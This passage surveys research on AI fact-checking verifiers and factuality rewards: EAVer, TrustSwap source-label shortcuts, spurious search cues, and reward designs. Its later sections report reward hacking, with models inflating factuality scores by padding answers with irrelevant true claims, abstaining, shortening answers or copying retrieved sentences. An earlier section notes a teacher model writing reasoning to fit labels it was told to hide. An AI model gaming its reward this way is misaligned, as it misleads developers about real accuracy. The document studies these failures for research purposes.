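A weakness of the confidence rule is that EAVer may never search for evidence on a false claim if it has high confidence that the claim is true, as it could for "Obama was born in Chicago". On a second dataset, EAVer correctly judged 85% of high-confidence claims, 80% of low-confidence claims and only 67% of medium-confidence claims. The researchers suggest that medium-confidence claims often concern familiar subjects, where a search returns pages that are easy to misread. For example, a search for "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922" may find pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922.

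### Learning from a teacher that knew the answers

To create training examples, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 long answers, a list of the claims in each and the correct labels. Opus had to search a collection of 1.1 million passages and reach those labels without mentioning that it already knew them. Automatic checks discarded any example with a wrong label, a formatting error, more than eight searches or a phrase such as "gold label". This left 1,447 examples, or trajectories, containing 19,334 verdicts, of which 70% were "supported". The researchers then removed the labels from the prompts and trained smaller models, including Qwen3-8B, to reproduce what Opus had written.

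A teacher model that is given the label can write a summary that fits it even when the evidence is weak, and a scan for forbidden phrases won't catch that, though human reviewers did approve 98% of the trajectories they spot-checked. Opus also saw the labels when it chose the confidence levels. If it marked unsupported claims as uncertain more often than supported ones, the smaller model could learn that a claim worth searching for is probably unsupported, whatever the search finds. The paper doesn't break down the labels by confidence level, so it is hard to tell whether this happened.

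### Correcting only the verdict

The second training stage targets cases where the model found enough evidence but still gave the wrong verdict. The researchers kept the original text as the rejected version and corrected only the verdict to make the preferred version, leaving the claims, searches, evidence and summaries unchanged. Of the 794 pairs, 405 change "supported" to "unsupported" and 389 do the reverse, so a model can't satisfy them all by always answering "unsupported".

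The training method is a form of direct preference optimization. For a prompt $x$ and a version $y$ of the text, let

$$r(y)=\sum_{t\in D}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $D$ is the set of positions where a verdict appears, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy from before this stage. If $y^+$ is the preferred version and $y^-$ the rejected one, the loss is

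$$-\log\sigma\bigl(0.1\,(r(y^+)-r(y^-))\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the model shifts probability from the wrong verdict to the right one. Because the sum covers only verdicts, the model gets no direct reward for changing its searches or the wording of its summaries.

This is a sensible way to reduce errors that occur after a successful search. But EAVer's pairs keep the evidence fixed, unlike VitaminC's, where the evidence changes and the correct label changes with it. EAVer could therefore lower the loss partly by learning what kinds of claims tend to be unsupported. None of the paper's tests changes the evidence while keeping the claim fixed, so they don't show how much EAVer's verdicts depend on the evidence it finds.

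### How often unsupported claims get through

The false support rate is the share of unsupported claims that a verifier accepts:

$$\text{false support rate}=\frac{\text{unsupported claims judged "supported"}}{\text{all unsupported claims}}.$$

Accuracy can hide this error. If seven of ten claims are supported, a verifier that accepts everything is 70% accurate but has a false support rate of 100%. Its macro-F1 is 0.41, because its F1 on the unsupported class is zero. A verifier that rejects everything has a false support rate of zero, so false support rate is best read alongside macro-F1.

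The table gives results on the VeriFastScore dataset, which supplied EAVer's training examples, and on FaStFact-Bench, which EAVer didn't train on. The VeriFastScore dataset shares its name with the pipeline. FIRE is the iterative method that Usmanova and colleagues adapted for Opus.

| Verifier | Searches per answer | VeriFastScore: false support | VeriFastScore: macro-F1 | FaStFact-Bench: false support | FaStFact-Bench: macro-F1 |
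|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 89% | 0.50 | 90% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | none | 74% | 0.61 | 61% | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 69% | 0.65 | 42% | 0.72 |
| FActScore | 36 | 57% | 0.65 | 47% | 0.65 |
| SAFE | 107 | 64% | 0.63 | 66% | 0.62 |
| VeriScore | 19 | 55% | 0.63 | 50% | 0.61 |
| FIRE | 38 | 64% | 0.63 | 48% | 0.69 |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 38% | 0.71 | 36% | 0.65 |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3 | 41.6% | 0.73 | 36% | 0.74 |

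Under EAVer's instructions, a claim is unsupported whenever the evidence doesn't confirm a specific date, number or name, so some unsupported claims may be true. A model judging from memory can't know which true claims the evidence didn't confirm, so the 69% for Opus doesn't mean that it believes 69% of falsehoods.

Access to search does not by itself make a model reliably reject unsupported claims. SAFE ran on GPT-4.1, which accepted 74% of unsupported claims on the first dataset without search and still accepted 64% with SAFE's hundred or so searches. On FaStFact-Bench, SAFE accepted slightly more unsupported claims than GPT-4.1 did alone. FIRE also accepted 64% on the first dataset, but this figure is less certain because FIRE's scores there match SAFE's almost to the second decimal place, which may be a mistake in the table. The two verifiers trained for this task, VeriFastScore and EAVer,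 accepted the fewest unsupported claims on both datasets.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because each system extracted its own claims and the scores cover only those that matched the annotators' claims. On FaStFact-Bench, FActScore and FIRE had far fewer matching claims than EAVer.

EAVer's 41.6% appears to have been measured before the preference stage. That stage lowered the false support rate of another version, based on Qwen2.5-7B, from 38.5% to 34.2% and slightly raised macro-F1. After both stages, that version still accepts about a third of unsupported claims.

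### A pipeline that rejects too much

SAFE makes the opposite mistake on harder material. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on claims from long research reports written by AI systems. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, SAFE was 55.9% accurate and DeepFact's own verifier 83.4%. SAFE rejected 59% of the supported claims, and its precision and recall imply that it accepted only about 20% of the unsupported ones. GPT-Researcher, another search agent running on GPT-4.1, accepted 99% of the supported claims but also more than 70% of the unsupported ones. So the same model can reject too many claims or accept too many, depending on how the system around it searches and reads.

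SAFE is probably too strict here because it gets only search snippets, and the detail that settles a technical claim may be in a table or footnote. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) found that SAFE's verdicts matched people's on 82% of about 120 claims about research papers, compared with 88% for a judge that could open the full sources. DeepFact's verifier also retrieves whole documents and generates follow-up questions about each, which costs \$1.16 per claim. Checking claims in groups of five cuts the cost to \$0.30 but lowers accuracy to 77.9%.

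### Rewarding the steps as well as the verdict

Another way to train a verifier is reinforcement learning, which lets it try several searches for the same claim and rewards the attempts that work. *From Verdict to Process* (Yang, He and colleagues, June 2026) rewarded a model for the questions it asked about a claim and the answers it found, as well as for the final verdict. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way had an AVeriTeC score of 48.0, compared with 31.0 when only the verdict was rewarded.

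Part of that 17-point gain comes from questions and answers that more closely match the annotators', rather than from better verdicts. The AVeriTeC score counts a correct verdict only if the model's questions and answers are similar enough to the annotators', and the extra rewards were for the same kind of similarity. Plain accuracy rose by 7 points, from 62.8% to 70.2%, which is a better estimate of how much the verdicts improved.

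### Frontier models with search

Most of these verifiers use small models, and a frontier model with search might make their special training unnecessary. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to search and judge claims, first on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, and compared it with GPT-5.4. The table shows accuracy on six datasets. Qwen's training claims came from the first three.

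| Dataset | GPT-5.4, no search | GPT-5.4, with search | Qwen3-8B, with search | Trained Qwen3-8B, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 53.4% | 77.0% | 57.8% | 75.4% |
| SciFact | 79.3% | 79.3% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| QuanTemp++ (numerical claims) | 44.1% | 65.2% | 49.9% | 86.9% |
| ClaimPlus (recent claims) | 51.3% | 66.9% | 55.0% | 65.6% |
| Climate-FEVER | 48.6% | 45.6% | 42.3% | 47.2% |
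| HealthFC (health claims) | 61.5% | 55.9% | 30.0% | 57.3% |
| Average | 56.3% | 65.0% | 50.6% | 70.4% |

The trained Qwen model's overall lead comes from the datasets it trained on. On the other three, it averaged 56.7%, close to the 56.1% for GPT-5.4 with search. That is still impressive for a much smaller model, and well above the 42.4% that Qwen averaged on them with search but no training.

GPT-5.4's gains from search may be inflated. The Qwen models were blocked from fact-checking websites, but the block didn't apply to OpenAI's search tool, which GPT-5.4 used. The claims in AVeriTeC and ClaimPlus come from professional fact-checkers, so GPT-5.4 could have found their published verdicts. On ClaimPlus, it identified every supported claim and never labeled an unsupported claim as supported, which would be surprising if it had relied only on other sources.

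Search also made GPT-5.4 less likely to answer "not enough information" when that was the correct label. On HealthFC, it gave that answer for 60% of such claims without search, but for only 46% with it. The share fell on all four datasets that include the label, although on AVeriTeC and ClaimPlus, GPT-5.4's "not enough information" answers were correct far more often with search. Pavlíček and colleagues' much smaller judge had a similar problem when it could search all of Wikipedia.

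Finding a good source seems to help more than having access to the web. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. Web search brought only moderate gains, while supplying PolitiFact's own summaries more than tripled macro-F1 on average. PolitiFact wrote those summaries after checking the claims, so supplying them is close to giving the models the answers.

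High accuracy can also be misleading for frontier models. *FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 with search correctly judged 92.7% of the claims in 50 answers. But the reported precision and recall imply that about 94% of those claims were true, so accepting every claim would have been slightly more accurate.

GPT-5.2 did much better at catching unsupported claims in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), missing only one of the 46 that a human annotator had identified. Gemini-3 Flash missed none, but the researchers had used its verdicts to balance the sample, so unsupported claims that it accepts were probably underrepresented in the test.

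Choosing a stronger model may matter less when the task is only to check a citation. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared how well eight models judged whether cited sources supported the claims. F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, but the confidence intervals all overlapped.

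## TrustSwap: verdicts that follow source labels instead of evidence

Search gives a verifier new cues as well as new facts. Many fact-checking systems label each source's reliability, such as HIGH for a government website or LOW for a tabloid, and the label could sway the verdict regardless of what the source's text says. In September 2026, Jianchang Su, Yiwei Yang and Wei Zhang tested for this in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*. Their test, TrustSwap, swaps the HIGH and LOW labels without changing the evidence.

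### How the test works

The model receives a claim and several evidence texts, each with its web domain and a source label of HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or UNKNOWN. It returns a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a yes or no on whether it needs more search, though none takes place. TrustSwap then swaps all HIGH and LOW labels and runs the model again. The model always picks the most probable next token, so only the labels can change its answer.

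Su and colleagues propose that the evidence should determine a model's verdict, and that source labels should affect only its confidence and its request for more search. One reason is that labels can be wrong, out of date or tampered with. Another is that a model can express doubt about its sources through its confidence and search request, without changing the verdict.

The main measure is the flip rate, the share of confident verdicts that change after the swap. A verdict counts as confident if the model's confidence is at least 0.7 before or after the swap. The test covers 984 claims from AVeriTeC, 200 from SciFact and 400 from CONFACT. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CONFACT, a set of claims with conflicting sources.

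FEVER's symmetric test set was an earlier counterfactual design in which the correct verdict changed with the facts. In TrustSwap the correct verdict stays the same, so a model that always answered "refuted" would never flip and would pass. The flip rate is therefore informative only alongside accuracy.

### Two verdicts that changed

One AVeriTeC claim is that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed thousands of gang members. The evidence is two passages from ice.gov, giving the figures 5,396 and 5,872. With HIGH source labels, a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen3-4B returned "supported" with a confidence of 0.95 and no request for more search. With LOW labels, it returned "not enough information" with a confidence between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the training run, and a request for more search. By Su and colleagues' rule, the lower confidence and the search request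 are correct, but the new verdict is an error.

Another claim is that people did not practise social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. One text says the church would admit only 240 people because of social distancing. Another, from Facebook, says the senior pastor referred to social distancing. The model answered "supported" with a confidence of 0.95 when the Facebook source was labelled LOW, and "refuted" with the same confidence when it was labelled HIGH.

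The claim about the funeral is false, so the swap corrected the verdict. But both texts pointed to "refuted" before the swap too, and the model gave that answer only when a label changed. Both verdict changes occurred in all five training runs.

### How often labels changed the verdict

Su and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning to check claims. They also tested the model from *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a 3-billion-parameter fact-checker trained with reinforcement learning. The first three columns of figures are for AVeriTeC with a neutral prompt, and the last column gives the range over three datasets and two prompts. A reversal is a change between "supported" and "refuted", and an abstention flip is a change to or from "not enough information".

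| Model | Flip rate | Reversals | Abstention flips | Flip rate, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 4.1–19.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 8.9% | 1.9% | 7.0% | 3.8–20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% | 6.3% | 4.9–15.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.5% | 6.7–22.6% |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% | 17.7% | 15.8–50.0% |

Changing only the source labels altered 4% to 23% of the Qwen3 models' confident verdicts and up to half of Veri-R1's. Veri-R1's figures may not reflect its normal performance, because Su and colleagues ran it with their own prompt format instead of the one used in its training.

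The models treated the labels as signs of reliability. In 49 of 50 comparisons, their confidence fell when the swap lowered trust and rose when the swap raised it. Their requests for more search moved in the opposite direction, also in 49 of 50 comparisons.

A second prompt told the models that the label was not a signal of truth and should not change the verdict, but the flip rate rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. For the fine-tuned 4B model on AVeriTeC, it rose from 8.9% to 20.0%. This is a poor test of whether instructions work, because the same prompt advised asking for more search "rather than committing to a definitive verdict" when only low-trust sources were available. Nearly all of the 20.0% came from abstention flips, and reversals fell slightly, from 1.9% to 1.4%.

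### Whether a label should affect the verdict

One objection to the rule is that a source's reliability is legitimate evidence. Ge and colleagues cite a claim that Paul Pogba quit international football over remarks by the French president. A search returned opposing articles from the BBC and Mehr News Agency, which a ratings service considers untrustworthy. A checker that ignored the sources would have little reason to prefer either article. Ge and colleagues found that information about the sources made language models' verdicts on claims like this significantly more accurate.

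Sources matter even more when search results contain false or misleading pages. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, put one false article at the top of the results in a simulated web of thousands of articles, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65% to 18%. GPT-5 hardly searched more than before, although accurate articles were still available. People's accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a research agent exposed to a false claim got 12 of 100 questions right when it had to search for the evidence, but 91 when it received all the evidence along with the false claim. Much of the harm came from incomplete searching. The prompt also matters. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, took questions that models had answered correctly from memory and asked them again with passages containing one false statement. GPT-5.6 adopted the false answer about 20% of the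 time when the prompt gave the documents priority, and about 8% when it allowed the model to rely on its own knowledge. Fact-checking has the same problem. All eight models that Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested in *Worse than Zero-shot?* judged political claims less accurately with retrieved Reddit posts than without them. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, measured relative F1 losses of up to 46.9% from false passages in training evidence. *DeepStress* (2026) recommends designing search agents to take source reliability into account explicitly.

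Su and colleagues accept that other rules are defensible, so they count reversals and abstentions separately. A developer who thinks a model should abstain when its sources are unreliable can treat only the reversals as errors.

A calculation supports this distinction. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before any search, and a source reports correctly with probability $r$. If the source says the claim is true, the probability that the claim is true is $r$. At $r=0.95$, "supported" is a reasonable verdict. At $r=0.5$, the source gives no information, so the right verdict is "not enough information". Switching to "refuted" would make sense only if $r$ were well below 0.5, which would mean the source is usually wrong.

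Disagreement between sources changes this. If one source with reliability $a$ says that the claim is true, and an independent one with reliability $b$ says that it is false, the odds that it is true are

$$\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{1-b}{b}.$$

With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.6$, the odds are 6 to 1 in favour. Swapping the two reliabilities makes the odds 6 to 1 against, so the verdict should reverse.

Su and colleagues argue that most of the reversals they found can't be excused this way. For the fine-tuned 4B model, 74% occurred where the evidence had at least one HIGH source and no LOW ones, so the swap lowered all the HIGH sources together. This argument is a little too strong, because the evidence could also include MEDIUM sources, whose labels don't change. The swap could then turn the most trusted source into the least trusted. Some of these reversals may be reasonable, and the paper doesn't report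 how many. The reversal on John Lewis's funeral is still an error, because the two texts didn't disagree.

The ICE verdict is easier to defend. A human fact-checker who learned that the only source for a figure was unreliable would be right to hold back. But the strict rule is safer when labels are easy to tamper with or often wrong. Even people disagree about them, and Ge and colleagues' annotators trusted about 70% of the sources that the ratings service had flagged as misleading.

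### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning raised the 8B model's flip rate from 10.5% to 15.0%, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 67.0% to 65.1%. The flip rate also rose in the other five settings. The reward covered the answer's format, the verdict's correctness and the choice of evidence to cite, but had no term for source labels.

The training claims probably explain the increase. Of the 311 claims, all those with a LOW source had "refuted" as the correct verdict, and those with either of the other verdicts had only HIGH sources. A model could therefore earn more reward by treating a LOW label as a sign that a claim is false, just as a FEVER classifier could lower its loss by relying on "did not". Su and colleagues list this correlation as a limitation and recommend training data without it, but they did not test whether it caused the increase.

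The pattern of flips doesn't fit this explanation well. If the 8B model had learned to associate LOW with "refuted", lowering the labels should have turned more "supported" verdicts into "refuted" ones. Instead, reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%, and the whole increase in flips came from abstention flips, which doubled. No training claim with the verdict "not enough information" had a LOW source, so the training data gave the model no basis for associating the two.

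Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning made the model more likely to abstain in general. It answered "not enough information" for 16% of claims before training and 26% after. More claims could therefore be close to the threshold between a firm verdict and an abstention, where changing the source label can change the answer. Repeating the training with source labels that don't correlate with the verdicts would help distinguish these explanations.

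Whether fine-tuning made the 8B model worse also depends on the rule. If only reversals count as errors, it improved.

Much of the dependence on labels must have existed before this training, since the original 8B model already had a flip rate of 10.5%. Veri-R1's flips can't come from these 311 claims either, because He et al. trained it on FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER, another fact-checking dataset, with searches limited to a trusted collection of documents.

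General language models prefer some sources to others even without training in fact-checking. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, and attributed each fact to an invented source. Eleven models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. This is sensible when nothing else separates two facts. But repeating the fact from the less credible source could reverse the preference, even though repetition by the same source adds no evidence.

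### Training on both versions of the labels

Su and colleagues' remedy, trust-swap augmentation, uses each training claim twice, once with the original labels and once with HIGH and LOW swapped. The correct verdict is the same both times, so the labels no longer help the classifier predict it.

The underlying training method has the model write eight answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose that, with LOW labels on the ICE passages, five answers are "supported" and three are "not enough information". The five correct answers earn above-average rewards, so training makes "supported" more likely even with those labels. The original and swapped versions form separate groups. The reward doesn't restrict how labels affect the model's confidence or search requests.

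The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with trust-swap augmentation on AVeriTeC, using the neutral prompt.

| | 4B, ordinary | 4B, both label versions | 8B, ordinary | 8B, both label versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 8.9% | 7.8% | 15.0% | 14.7% |
| Reversals | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Abstention flips | 7.0% | 5.9% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Accuracy | 61.7% | 62.3% | 65.1% | 64.2% |

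For the 4B model, the flip rate fell significantly in four of the six settings, by 7% to 35% of its original value. The model's confidence still responded to the labels about as much as before, so the model had not simply learned to ignore them. The improvement also carried over to a change that was not in the training data. When Su and colleagues replaced every label with UNKNOWN, the flip rate was 6.5%, compared with 7.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

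This gain is real but modest, and in the main setting it came entirely from fewer abstention flips. Augmentation did not reduce reversals there, so it did not help a developer who counts only reversals as errors. It also failed on the 29 most persistent claims, which had flipped in at least four of the five ordinary training runs. Each still flipped in at least one of the three runs with augmentation.

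At 8B, the effect was too small to detect. The flip rate fell by an estimated 0.4 points (95% interval −2.2 to +1.3), and reversals increased slightly. Su and colleagues suggest that the learning rate may be the reason. They had cut it to a quarter of the 4B value because the higher rate made training unstable, and the lower rate may have weakened the signal from the swapped examples. Training also lasted only 25 steps, so a longer run on more claims might have a larger effect.

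### Irrelevant cues that trigger a search

A cue can also affect whether a model searches. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 500 factual questions, which usually need a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually need a Python program. In one version, they put a tag resembling a web-index reference in front of every factual question. They then added the tag to mathematics problems, where searching doesn't help.

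The model searched the web for 40.1% of a set of school mathematics problems when they had the tag, and for 0.9% of the same problems without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so a developer who checked only the answers would probably miss the extra searches. On harder problems, the tag raised the search rate from 2.7% to 22.6%.

The effect depended on how reliably the cue predicted the tool. For another cue, an instruction about the answer's format, searches increased by 8 to 12 points when 80% of the training examples with the cue were search questions, but the increase disappeared at 70%.

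Tags that suggested programming had little effect on the use of Python. During training, the model had improved greatly on the factual questions but hardly at all on the mathematics. Yang, Zhang and colleagues infer that a model associates a cue with a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well. This is plausible but not established, since they tested only two tools, with one training run per condition. The cue's meaning also mattered, because programming tags on factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points.

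Supervising the decision to search reduced the tag's effect on searches to zero on both sets of problems, without lowering accuracy. GPT-5 Nano judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the model lost half a point of reward for every unnecessary one.

A verifier that learns when to search, as EAVer does, could similarly come to rely on a claim's topic or phrasing when making that decision. An unnecessary search mostly wastes time and money, but a cue that discouraged searching would be more serious because the verifier would then judge the claim from memory. The experiments measured only unnecessary searches.

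### Irrelevant features of the documents

Even after a search succeeds, a document's form can affect how a model uses it. In *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered Wikipedia passages without changing their meaning. They simplified the language, reordered sentences, converted the text to formats such as HTML, or added an invented date or web address. They used a language model to check that each rewritten passage and its original implied each other.

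They then measured how often an answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When Mistral 7B read passages that contained the answers to questions it could already answer from memory, simpler wording made 7.3% of its answers wrong and corrected 7.7%. Its accuracy rose only from 73.0% to 73.4%, even though 15% of the results changed. HTML made 9.3% of answers wrong and corrected 3.7%.

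Stronger models were more stable, but these changes still affected them. On a test set of cases that had tripped up two small models, adding a Twitter address to the passage made GPT-4o switch between right and wrong answers in 11% of them. As with TrustSwap, some of these switches could reflect reasonable doubt about the source. Written reasoning didn't help, as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was less stable than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, for all five types of change. These are older models answering questions, so the rates may differ for current models judging claims.

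Training Llama 3.1 8B on both versions of each passage made it more stable, and this is the same idea as trust-swap augmentation. On the test set of difficult cases, the share of results that stayed the same after a change of style rose from 10% to 96.5%. That exaggerates the benefit, because Yang, Wu and colleagues had chosen those cases partly because this model failed on them. On different questions, with pages from Bing, the better of their two training methods raised the average share of unchanged results across all five types of change from 92% to 96%.

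## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the checker

A spurious cue does more damage when developers use a factuality score to train a language model than when they use it to grade finished text. Suppose confident phrasing goes with true answers 80% of the time in a classifier's training data, so the classifier scores confident answers higher. The cue is equally reliable on other answers from the same source. But a model rewarded by this classifier can learn to phrase everything confidently, which is much easier than learning new facts. Its scores then rise, even though its phrasing no longer carries any information about which answers are true.

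The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which uses the checker's score as a reward and makes whatever behavior raises it more likely. When a model raises its reward without getting better at the intended task, researchers call it reward hacking.

### Section headings in preference data

Preference data can contain spurious cues before any training starts. RewardBench 2, a benchmark for the reward models that score answers during training, generally pairs each prompt with one preferred answer and several rejected ones. To look for cues in this data, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had GPT-4o suggest surface patterns and write each one as a short program, without showing it which answers were preferred. They kept the patterns that predicted whether an answer was preferred in both of two separate parts of the data.

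In the factuality subset, the strongest pattern was the presence of section headings, which went with the preferred answer at an odds ratio of 2.83. If $p_1$ is the share of answers with headings that were preferred, and $p_0$ is the same share for answers without headings, the odds ratio is

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

Here $p_1$ was 0.47, which gives odds of about 0.89. Dividing by 2.83 gives odds of 0.31 for answers without headings, so $p_0$ is about 0.24. Headings therefore roughly double an answer's chance of being preferred, although an answer with headings is still slightly more likely to be rejected.

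A reward model that favors headings would get a somewhat higher factuality score on this benchmark, and a language model trained on its scores might then add headings to everything. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test whether any reward model favors headings, and a strong correlation between a cue and a label doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on the cue. In their experiments on natural language inference, negation had an odds ratio of 2.86 and influenced both BERT and RoBERTa. Another pattern had an odds ratio of 10 but no clear effect on either model, though that test had only 27 examples.

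### A yes-or-no reward based on retrieval

A reward that compares answers with retrieved documents should be harder to raise through formatting, because adding headings to an answer doesn't change the content of those documents. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such reward, the binary retrieval-augmented reward.

Before training, the team collected real chatbot prompts that call for facts. They searched Google for each one, using an existing response as the query, and saved up to ten web pages. During training, the model writes an answer, and a word-matching search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages. A larger language model, Qwen3-32B, is then given the prompt, the whole answer and the passages. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

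"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as a correct answer. A model could get a perfect reward by never answering. To discourage this, the training objective includes a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The KL term measures how much their output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

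The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. For long answers, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that retrieved documents don't support. For short questions, it is the share answered wrongly when the model is allowed to say "I don't know". The last column covers ten tests of other skills, such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. One of them is AlpacaEval, which tests the quality of open-ended answers.

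| Training | Hallucination, long answers | Hallucination, short questions | AlpacaEval | Average of ten other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Preference pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward: overall quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Reward: share of supported claims (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Reward: binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

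Most of the improvement comes from leaving claims out. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On the short questions in PopQA, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the time. The share of wrong answers fell by 44 percentage points, and the share of right answers fell by only about two. When the model had to guess, it was as accurate as before, so it had not lost the ability to give the correct answers it withheld.

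These gains don't come only from satisfying the training judge, because the team used different models to evaluate the answers. For long answers, they also applied a stricter rule that required documents to support a claim, not merely avoid contradicting it. The evidence that the model kept its other skills is weaker, because the team evaluated those skills with the same ten tests they had used to decide when to stop training. They stopped if the score on any test fell by more than 10%.

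### Why partial credit can cause trouble

Chen and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no reward because partial credit gives a model many small ways to raise its score. The mathematics of the objective supports them. The model that maximizes it satisfies

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With a yes-or-no reward, all accepted answers get the same factor, so they keep the relative probabilities they had in the original model. With a continuous reward, two good answers that score 0.8 and 0.9 get different factors. At $\beta=0.001$, the second factor is $e^{100}$ times the first, so a small difference caused by style or a noisy judge can largely determine which answer the model gives. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it moves the model in the same direction.

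One drawback of a yes-or-no reward is that it favors short answers, because each added claim could be wrong. A reward equal to the share of correct claims doesn't fall with length in this way. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a model trained with $\beta=0.001$ learned to give short, uninformative answers, and tripling $\beta$ prevented this.

Answer quality still fell when the team turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a cut-off of 0.5, so a yes-or-no score isn't enough by itself. They attribute the success of their version to combining a yes-or-no score with a judgment of the whole answer.

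The contradiction rule also leaves a gap. If the saved pages don't mention a false claim, the claim costs nothing.

### Five other factuality rewards, retested

Other methods for training factual models have not held up well in independent tests. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retrained five of them on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the results. It did not test the binary reward, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the results reported for that method.

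None of the five methods clearly beat the untrained model. Apart from one artifact, the only significant gain came from FactGRPO, a method that rewards supported claims. With irrelevant claims removed, it raised F1 on biographies from 0.325 to 0.342.

The artifact came from FAITH, whose reward accepts any answer that appears within the reference answer and so favors very short ones. After training, the model's biographies contained 0.4 supported claims on average, down from 12.0. Their precision was the highest of any method, but only because they made so few claims. Accuracy also fell from 42% to 17% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

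KnowRL had the opposite problem. Its reward was designed for short questions, and most of it didn't work on open-ended prompts. The trained model made more claims in its biographies, and the share that search results supported fell from 35% to 28%.

FactGRPO's reward depends mainly on the term

$$\frac{S}{1+T},$$

where $T$ is the number of claims and $S$ is the number that search results support. An answer with three supported claims out of four scores 0.60. Adding six true claims about something else raises this to 9/11, or 0.82. The full reward also includes a rating for relevance, but the rating has little influence, and Amatya and colleagues found that the average reward rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims.

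They call this reward hacking, but their results show only that the reward is vulnerable to it. Such claims appeared in 36% of the trained model's biographies, at the bottom of the 36–46% range for methods that gave long answers. The model also made slightly fewer claims than before training. It received only about a tenth of the published amount of training, so it may not have had time to exploit the weakness. Chen and colleagues' VeriScore run used a similar reward and had a larger effect. Hallucinations fell greatly, but the model's AlpacaEval score also fell by 12.5 points, and it tended to write superficial, general statements.

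The short training also means the original methods could work better than this comparison suggests. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once and updated only a small set of added weights.

Their check of VeriScore shows another problem with rewarding only supported claims. Two people labelled 300 claims, and where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on this score would lose reward for many good claims, which could push it toward stating facts that are easy to find. The contradiction rule avoids this problem, but it lets through false claims that the evidence doesn't mention.

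### Earning the reward by copying

When a model answers from retrieved passages, it can get its sentences accepted even more simply, by copying them from the passages. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studied a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. A copied sentence almost always passes. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the checker rejected Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences 3.7 times as often as its copied ones.

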